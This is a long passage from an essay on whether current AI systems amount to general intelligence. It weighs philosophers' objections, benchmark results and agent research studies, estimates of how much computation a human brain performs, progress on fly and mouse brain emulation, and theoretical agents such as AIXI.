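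The chess example works for skills that a system already has. It is less helpful for general intelligence, which includes the ability to learn. If both masters had to take up an unfamiliar game next week, the quick learner would have a great advantage. (Slow learning may also be a sign that engineers are missing a better method, which is a separate matter.)

### Replies to the comment

In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough lookup table would satisfy the comment's definition. He also argued that we should use everything we know when we infer intelligence from behaviour. We know that a colleague has a human brain, grew up among people and went to school, and we know how engineers built the language model. Similarly, a shopper can normally recognise an apple at a glance, but should look more carefully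 if she knows that the shop also sells wax fruit.

Maudlin's rule is a good one and weakens some of the comment's evidence. Because the models learn from so much human writing, a model that answers an exam question correctly may be repeating a published answer. But the rule also makes success on new problems more impressive, since there was no answer to repeat. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

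Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues against judging people and language models by the same outputs, as if both were black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know how language models work, because engineers designed them to predict text. He thinks this mechanism explains what the models do, so we needn't suppose they are intelligent. He says that establishing artificial general intelligence would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

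No computer could meet this requirement, because a computer's program and inputs always account for what it does, even if nobody can follow all the steps. Yet Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. His requirement would also have the odd result that people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Explaining how something works, such as a crane, doesn't usually give us a reason to doubt what it can do.

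Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out another gap in arguments of this kind. Evolution produced very complicated creatures simply by favouring whatever left more descendants, so describing people as "just" producers of children would miss their complexity. Predicting text might similarly require a network to develop complicated abilities. They add that engineers train current models in other ways too, such as by rewarding correct or helpful answers.

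The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence, and that it can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. In his view, intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and success at mathematics or science is only a result of that ability. He compares AI engineers to stage magicians. However well a trick works, we know it isn't magic because we know the magician uses ordinary methods.

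Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks. The comparison with magic is more important, but it works only because we already know that sleight of hand can't produce real magic. To show that computation can't produce real intelligence, Feser relies on Searle's argument about symbols and meaning, so his reply is only as strong as that argument. Even if he is right about understanding, a machine could still meet the comment's definition.

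Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a testable objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter in Nature. They say that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests are poor evidence of it. A model trained on questions very like those in a test may do badly on slightly different problems in real life. In one study they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

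This shows that agreement on easy cases can hide a difference that matters in other cases. It also gives us a reason to care about the inner process without settling what intelligence is, because a different process may eventually produce different behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the models' abilities "statistical approximation", but their argument depends little on that label, because their practical complaints would no longer apply if an approximation coped well with every new situation people could devise.

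The blog post *Turing cycles* suggests that the question may not have one answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense but not another. This fits the evidence about present systems quite well, though a system can still have more or fewer of these abilities.

### Bodies and goals

The comment's answers about Hawking and Delphi are short, and some critics argue in more detail that general intelligence requires a body and goals of its own. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base this argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles a situation offers to an agent with goals. A camper may use a stone to crack a nut, hold down a tent or prop open a car door. Nobody can list all the uses of a stone in advance, so Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can deal with affordances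 and that only organisms can discover new ones.

An algorithm doesn't need the list. Nobody could list all the prime numbers, but a short program can check whether any given number is prime. Uses for stones are much less clearly defined than primes, but a program that had learned enough about weight and wind could work out, without being told, that a stone would hold down a tent. To rule out every algorithm, Roli and colleagues would need to show that organisms do something no program can simulate, and the difficulty of writing a list doesn't show this.

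Requiring a body would also do little to restrict the substrate. Digital computers already control robots with cameras and hands, so a computer could meet the requirement without living cells. A requirement for goals would be harder to meet, because an organism's goals arise partly from its need to stay alive. If general intelligence required goals of that kind, a laptop would not qualify, but a machine that maintained itself might, whatever it was made of. Seth's view of consciousness leaves open the same possibility.

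Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, suggests that bodies matter because an intelligent being must adapt to feedback from its surroundings. He also points out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, so he is a poor example of intelligence without either. Both points seem right, but a computer can get feedback without a body, for instance by playing a game or running a program it has written and reading the error messages.

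Newell and Simon's standard refers to a system's own ends but sets no condition on where those ends come from. An assistant who starts work only when her employer asks may still be extremely capable if she can work out the smaller goals each job involves. A machine that needed somebody to spell out every step would be much less intelligent in practice, so it is worth testing how far present systems get without such help.

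### What current systems can do

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new. The system has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, infer their rules and goals, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has two very different scores depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages what the model remembers.

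ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of about $26,000, with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none".

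TNW rightly calls it misleading to compare the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness, as people often have. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. But the 99.9 per cent score is still relevant to what a digital computer can do, because the adapter is also a program. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would play badly too, and we would not judge her intelligence by that.

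ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, and that it turned the games into compact logical rules in a shorthand it had devised. This is very unlike looking up a stored conversation, and it is good evidence of the ability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues found lacking. But it covers only one kind of surroundings. The games are self-contained and always have a goal to find, whereas someone starting a business may not find out for years whether her plan was good.

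FrontierMath Tier 4 tests depth in a single subject, with research-level mathematics problems that have definite answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all its tiers, and the corrected Tier 4 contains only 43 problems. Even so, hardly any human could do as well across so many branches of mathematics. The result shows expert ability at solving problems that somebody else has chosen and made precise, but mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth solving. It is also no evidence about other kinds of work, such as bookkeeping or bringing up children.

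METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by themselves. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. A horizon of 16 hours suggests that a model can choose many intermediate steps for itself and recover from some mistakes. But most of METR's tasks involve software and have results that a computer can check, so a long horizon on them doesn't imply a long one in work where success is a matter of judgement.

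Research is work of that sort. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it run programs and act on the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers from them. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers judged their work.

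The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. This is evidence that a system can carry out a long series of technical steps without being able to decide which steps would answer an open question. The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, the judges had already spent months on their own approach, and the agents predate GPT-6 Astra. The standard was also higher than the one people usually apply to each other, since most generally intelligent people couldn't answer a machine-learning research question in six days either.

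## How much computation a brain performs

A machine that falls short of human intelligence may need a better algorithm or more compute. One way to judge whether it needs more compute is to estimate how much would match a human brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. A modern phone can reach the lowest estimate, but all the world's computers together fall far short of the highest. Some of the spread comes from ignorance about the brain, but much of it comes from people estimating different things.

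### Three quantities

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a brain has no FLOP/s rating of its own. People can only estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need for a particular purpose:

- To copy a brain's physics, the computer would calculate what the cells or molecules do, in whatever detail the programmer chose.
- To match a brain's performance by the brain's own methods, it would reproduce only the processes that affect how well a person thinks and acts.
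- To match that performance as cheaply as possible, it would run the most efficient program with the same abilities, which might work quite differently from a brain.

The compute needed to match a brain ranges from what the most efficient program would use to what a copy of the brain's physics would use. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts.

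The summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the builder can study only one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, the builder knows that 100,000 is enough, but not the smallest number that would do. If it is made of steel, it isn't even clear what "the equivalent number of bricks" would mean.

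### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's parts. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by affecting the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

Neurons signal mainly with spikes, which travel along the axon, a long, branching fibre, and reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying the two means that spikes arrive at synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second across the whole brain.

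In a simple model, each arrival of a spike at a synapse takes about one FLOP to simulate, because the computer only adds a number to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arrival in case synapses are more complicated, which brings the total for the brain to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The leaky neuron described earlier, updated every millisecond, would need a few thousand. The top of the range would be enough for equations that model the channels in the cell's membrane. For about 10¹¹ neurons, the total is also between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so adding it hardly changes the range.

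The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He argues similarly that other signals, such as diffusing chemicals and local electric fields, may matter to thought but are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so a computer could update them less often or in less detail. This partly answers Cao's worry about nitric oxide. The argument doesn't apply if thought depends on fast molecular events inside each cell that no short formula can summarise.

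Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent. He describes these as personal degrees of confidence, and warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method measures the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by those factors gives 10¹²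 to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain.

But Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signalling that something expected hasn't appeared. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He treats this result as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires and the retina is more specialised than most of the brain.

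An estimate based on the visual cortex is very different. The neural network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise around ten images a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If the visual cortex did nothing else and made up 1 to 10 per cent of the brain, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. Nobody knows how much computation to add for these, so the method is hard to rely on.

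### The limit from energy

A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Ordinary arithmetic erases information. If a machine adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 1 and 4 also add up to 5.

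At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit), so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's computation.

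The energy-based ceiling holds only if the brain's useful work consists of steps that erase information and take little computation to imitate, and this assumption is its weak point. A planet, for example, gives off almost no heat in following its orbit, yet a computer has to do a lot of arithmetic to calculate where it goes. Carlsmith thinks the brain's true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

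If the assumption is right, the real figure is probably far below the ceiling. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* notes that a bit switched with the minimum energy would be wrong half the time. Reliable switching takes up to about one electronvolt, some fifty times more, which would lower the ceiling to roughly 10²⁰. Brains also use a great deal of energy to send signals. A spike uses energy all the way along an axon, but it arrives as the same spike, so no information is lost.

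Carlsmith briefly discusses one more method, which infers the brain's computing capacity from how much its parts communicate. AI Impacts used a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links in a large network, and estimated that the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Supercomputers that follow links this fast can do about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But they were built to do a lot of arithmetic for each message they send, and the brain's ratio of arithmetic to communication may be quite different.

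### How much detail to copy

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a brain. AI Impacts reports the pair's estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, modelling the cells' electrical behaviour in detail would take 10²² FLOP/s, and modelling their metabolism as well would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

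Even the lowest of these is a thousand times Carlsmith's preferred figure. Much of a gap this size can come from different assumptions about how often a program updates each synapse. A program that updates 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, at one FLOP per update, needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second, it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

A study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) suggests that the low estimates leave out important computation inside individual neurons. They trained neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. They needed a network with five to eight layers. When they removed from the model neuron one kind of receptor, which makes a synapse's effect depend on the activity of neighbouring synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was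 enough.

Carlsmith discusses an earlier version of the study and says it could suggest a figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, ten thousand times the highest figure he allowed.

This is good evidence that adding up inputs, as a leaky neuron does, isn't enough to predict exactly when a cortical cell fires. It is weaker evidence about the compute required, because a network trained from scratch may be an inefficient way to describe a cell. In *The ELM Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed model with fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers. At two FLOP per number every millisecond, this would come to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a whole brain. No one has shown that intelligence depends on getting each spike right to the millisecond, and brains work despite a good deal of noise.

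### Whether a gaming computer would do

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for a much lower figure. He gives a 75 per cent probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level intelligence at human speed. He sets a high standard for "human-level", the ability to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. But he assumes that people have already found the algorithm and spent about three years improving it, so his estimate is closer than Carlsmith's to the amount of computation the most efficient program would need.

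He begins with Carlsmith's method and chooses values near the bottom of each range. He thinks one FLOP per arriving spike is plenty, because the interactions between neighbouring synapses, which made Beniaguev's networks so deep, may amount to "just some ANDs and ORs". If a few logical operations capture what these interactions contribute to thought, the depth of those networks is a poor guide to the compute a mind needs, but nobody has confirmed this hypothesis about the cortex.

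Byrnes then argues that someone who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. He guesses that understanding the algorithm might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, and admits he gives no justification for the number. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can perform.

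In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to emulate it perfectly in real time on a PC a thousand times faster, although imperfect emulators had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. A small loss of accuracy can therefore save a lot of compute. But even the imperfect emulators needed a processor about eight times faster than the original, and their programmers knew what the games were supposed to do.

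Memory may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, despite its 100 trillion synapses. He thought the kind of knowledge found in a language model would compress to around one gigabyte, and he multiplied by ten because that knowledge seems to take up about a tenth of the cortex. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card's 24 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also admitted confusing how much information a brain stores with how much it can store, which may need to be much larger for learning to work well, but he kept his 75 per cent estimate.

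Cannell counts synapses instead. He agrees that one graphics card of 2021 could do the arithmetic for a network the size of a brain, but says it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 cards could hold the network, and could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. Moving the data would also take a lot of power, about 300 kilowatts to read the whole network from memory 100 times a second. A brain avoids this power use because its synapses both store the connections and do the calculating.

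A graphics card's advertised speed also overstates how fast it could simulate a brain. The card reaches that speed when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers and uses each number many times. In a brain, each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others and is usually silent. A program that treated the missing connections as zeros would waste most of its arithmetic. If it skipped them, it would have to fetch a different number from memory nearly every time a spike arrived at a connection. At 10¹⁴ arrivals a second and one byte per number, it would need 100 times as much data each second as an RTX 4090 can fetch.

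Byrnes would reply that these are estimates of the compute needed to imitate neurons, which he doesn't propose to do. He also thinks that most of what a person knows is inactive at any moment, which is why a friend sometimes has to remind us of something we know. He may be right, but his figure then depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. His own greatest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and need much more compute as a result.

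### Emulating flies and mice

The most direct test of how much detail matters is to build a brain in a computer and see whether it works. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that the model must produce that behaviour through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might write just as she does. It would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one she never wrote down, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

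An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to the online *Research Report* (2025) from the same project. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring, or connectome, of a female and a male fly brain. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes how one group turned the female map into a working model made of leaky neurons, without a body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what circuits do in feeding and grooming. Even such simple model neurons can make these predictions when the wiring is right.

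These models still leave out a great deal, including most of the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which reports running the fly's network on brain-inspired chips, calls the wiring map only a first step because it includes neither the dynamics of real neurons nor learning.

The company Eon Systems claims to have gone further by connecting a model of 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which then moved in several natural ways (Envisioning's *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)*). Lifelike movement is a weak test because a well-designed virtual body can look natural even when its control system is crude. Switching off the same neurons in the model and in real flies, then comparing the results, would be a better test.

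Models of the worm *C. elegans* still reproduce only a few of its behaviours, even though it has only about 300 neurons and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some travelled as chemicals outside the synapses. This supports Cao's view that spikes and wiring don't fully explain what a brain does, though it doesn't show that simulating the rest would take a lot of computation.

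Researchers have barely begun to emulate the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece anyone has reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers can record from about a million mouse neurons at once, but too slowly to catch every spike. No one has recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain.

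*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation. Computing power is not holding the work back. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia AI chip, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to seven of them could hold the model. The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain nearly $9 trillion. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes modelling the human brain as still out of reach.

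### Brains and present hardware

By Nvidia's specifications, a Blackwell Ultra does roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and uses up to 1,400 watts. The table shows how many would supply the arithmetic for each estimate if they could work at full speed:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's preferred figure | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.4 kW |
| Top of his mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 40 | 56 kW |
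| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 400 | 560 kW |
| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 10²¹ | 400,000 | 560 MW |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | 4 million | 5.6 GW |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10²⁵ | 4 billion | 5.6 TW |

Companies now build AI data centres that draw about a gigawatt. If each accelerator takes 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a data centre of this size can run half a million of them, which together do about 10²¹ FLOP/s. That would be enough for every estimate in the table except the two for simulating cells in the most detail. Meeting the last estimate would take more electricity than the world uses.

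On Carlsmith's preferred figure, an accelerator uses about 28 times as much energy as the brain for the same work, because it does two and a half times the brain's work on 70 times the power. The half a gigawatt that Thagard cited would be right only if matching the brain took nearly 10²¹ FLOP/s. The accelerator's inefficiency would hardly matter in practice, because at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost 14 cents an hour for one accelerator and less than $6 an hour for 40.

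Memory changes these numbers more than energy does. If a human neuron takes the same resources to model as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron, simulating a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which about 140 accelerators could supply. But the simulation would also need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory, which would take between 4,500 and 9,000 accelerators, drawing 6 to 13 megawatts. Most of their arithmetic units would be idle, and the connections between accelerators might still be too slow to simulate the brain at its normal speed.

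## The argument that the missing piece is an algorithm

By many estimates, companies already own enough hardware to do a brain's arithmetic. They have not used it to build a machine that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, and some researchers conclude that what they lack is the right algorithm. This could mean any of three claims:

- **The running claim:** present hardware could run a general intelligence if somebody knew the program.
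- **The training claim:** present hardware could also produce that program by training, if somebody knew the right learning method.
- **The discovery claim:** more hardware would not help anyone find the program or the learning method.

Someone can accept the running and training claims and still reject the discovery claim. A pill that costs pennies to make may have cost a billion dollars to discover, and a program that runs on a laptop might likewise take years of failed experiments on enormous computers to find.

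### Trading hardware for a better method

The claims are hard to test because a better algorithm can make up for less hardware. Suppose a courier wants the shortest round trip from her depot through 19 addresses. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, so a program that measures a billion of them a second needs almost two years. A method that mathematicians published in 1962 finds the shortest route through each small group of addresses and uses the results for larger groups. It takes about 400 million steps, or less than half a second at a billion steps a second. The courier would need about 150 million computers to measure every route in that time.

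She is short of compute with the first program but has plenty with the second, on the same computer. Likewise, whether compute is the obstacle to general intelligence depends on which algorithm people have. At one extreme, they already have an algorithm that no amount of hardware can run.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared many psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one, but an intelligent player would notice if the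 coins were biased and change her guess.

Legg and Hutter turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

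The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. On this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have worked would score higher.

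*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A related problem is that K depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and that this number is small for any reasonable language. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so the ranking of agents might depend on which reasonable language is used.

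The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment and weights each by its simplicity and how well it fits what has happened so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so.

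AIXI's definition takes only a few lines, but no computer can run it. To be sure a program is the shortest description of something, a computer would have to know which shorter programs eventually stop, and no computer can determine this for every program (the halting problem). Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a computer can approach its value but can't calculate it exactly.

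Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits and lets each run for at most t steps before an action. It first searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate their own future reward. Then, before every action, it runs the programs that have such a proof and obeys the one that expects the most. The time for each action grows as t × 2^l. The table gives that time for a gigawatt data centre doing 10²¹ steps a second, if each program gets a million steps:

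| Longest program considered | Time for one action |
|---|---|
| 60 bits | 19 minutes |
| 80 bits | 38 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million years |
| 1,000 bits | more than 10²⁷⁸ years |

A hundred bits is about enough to store the words "Hello, world". A data centre a thousand times faster could consider programs only ten bits longer. So, in a sense, people have known a method for general intelligence for about 25 years, but it is as impractical as looking for proofs by testing every string of symbols.

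### Evidence from brains

The best evidence that an efficient method for general intelligence exists is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. This gives some support to the claim that the missing piece is an algorithm, though a method that is efficient in neurons might be very inefficient on chips.

The genome limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits to store and the whole genome takes 775 megabytes, slightly more than fits on a CD. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses would take at least 129,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections in an adult's brain. It must instead contain rules for growing a brain that learns the rest from experience.

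This is a good argument that the learning method is fairly simple, but not that it is missing. The program that trains a language model is also much shorter than 775 megabytes, even if the trained network fills thousands of gigabytes. Short programs are not easy to find either, as the table shows, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one. The genome can also leave out a lot that physics determines. For example, a gene specifies the order of a protein's parts, and the protein then folds by itself.

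Children learn from far fewer words than language models do. By the age of 13, a child has heard something like 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than 200,000 times as much language. Children also learn from what they see and touch, but blind children learn to talk without sight. Part of the difference is that language models learn far more facts than any child, in dozens of languages. Even so, people can pick up a new board game from one explanation and a few rounds, so engineers are probably missing a more efficient learning algorithm.

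If engineers had a method as efficient as the brain's, current hardware could quickly do the computation a brain does while growing up. At Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years. Half a million current accelerators could do that in about eight minutes at full speed, if the work could be divided among them. This is the strongest support for the training claim, although it depends on Carlsmith's figure being roughly right.

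In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell draws a different conclusion from similar numbers. He estimates that a brain does between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty years, and says that artificial networks trained with that much computation already have much, but not all, of human intelligence. He suggests that the gap remains partly because graphics processors move data hundreds of times more slowly than they calculate, whereas a brain does both at about the same rate. If he is right, limited memory bandwidth accounts for some of what looks like a missing algorithm.

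### Deutsch on creativity

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that programs lack creativity. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising them. Suppose a girl watches her uncle cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate him usefully, she has to guess that he wants to light a fire and work out what the groove is for. Deutsch says that Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses in light of evidence, can't produce such a guess because it can only choose among guesses she already has, or adjust them.

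AIXI avoids this problem by starting with every computable hypothesis, so it never needs a new one, but this requires an impossible amount of computation. A practical thinker has to arrive at a good guess without going through all the bad ones, and Deutsch is right that nobody has a general theory of how people do it.

Deutsch also thinks that engineers are going in the wrong direction. Since Turing designed a chess program in 1948, programmers have improved such programs by restricting them more and more narrowly to moves likely to win. A general intelligence could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that engineers will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective, because a thinker must be able to change its objectives. He thinks more hardware wouldn't help, because it affects only speed and memory.

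Evolution is a difficulty for this conclusion. Natural selection selected for only one thing in our ancestors, how many descendants they left, yet it produced people who invent games and sometimes choose to have no children. Selection by a fixed standard can therefore produce a thinker who doesn't follow that standard. Deutsch himself discusses evolving a general intelligence in a virtual world, and his main objection is that it would cause vast suffering.

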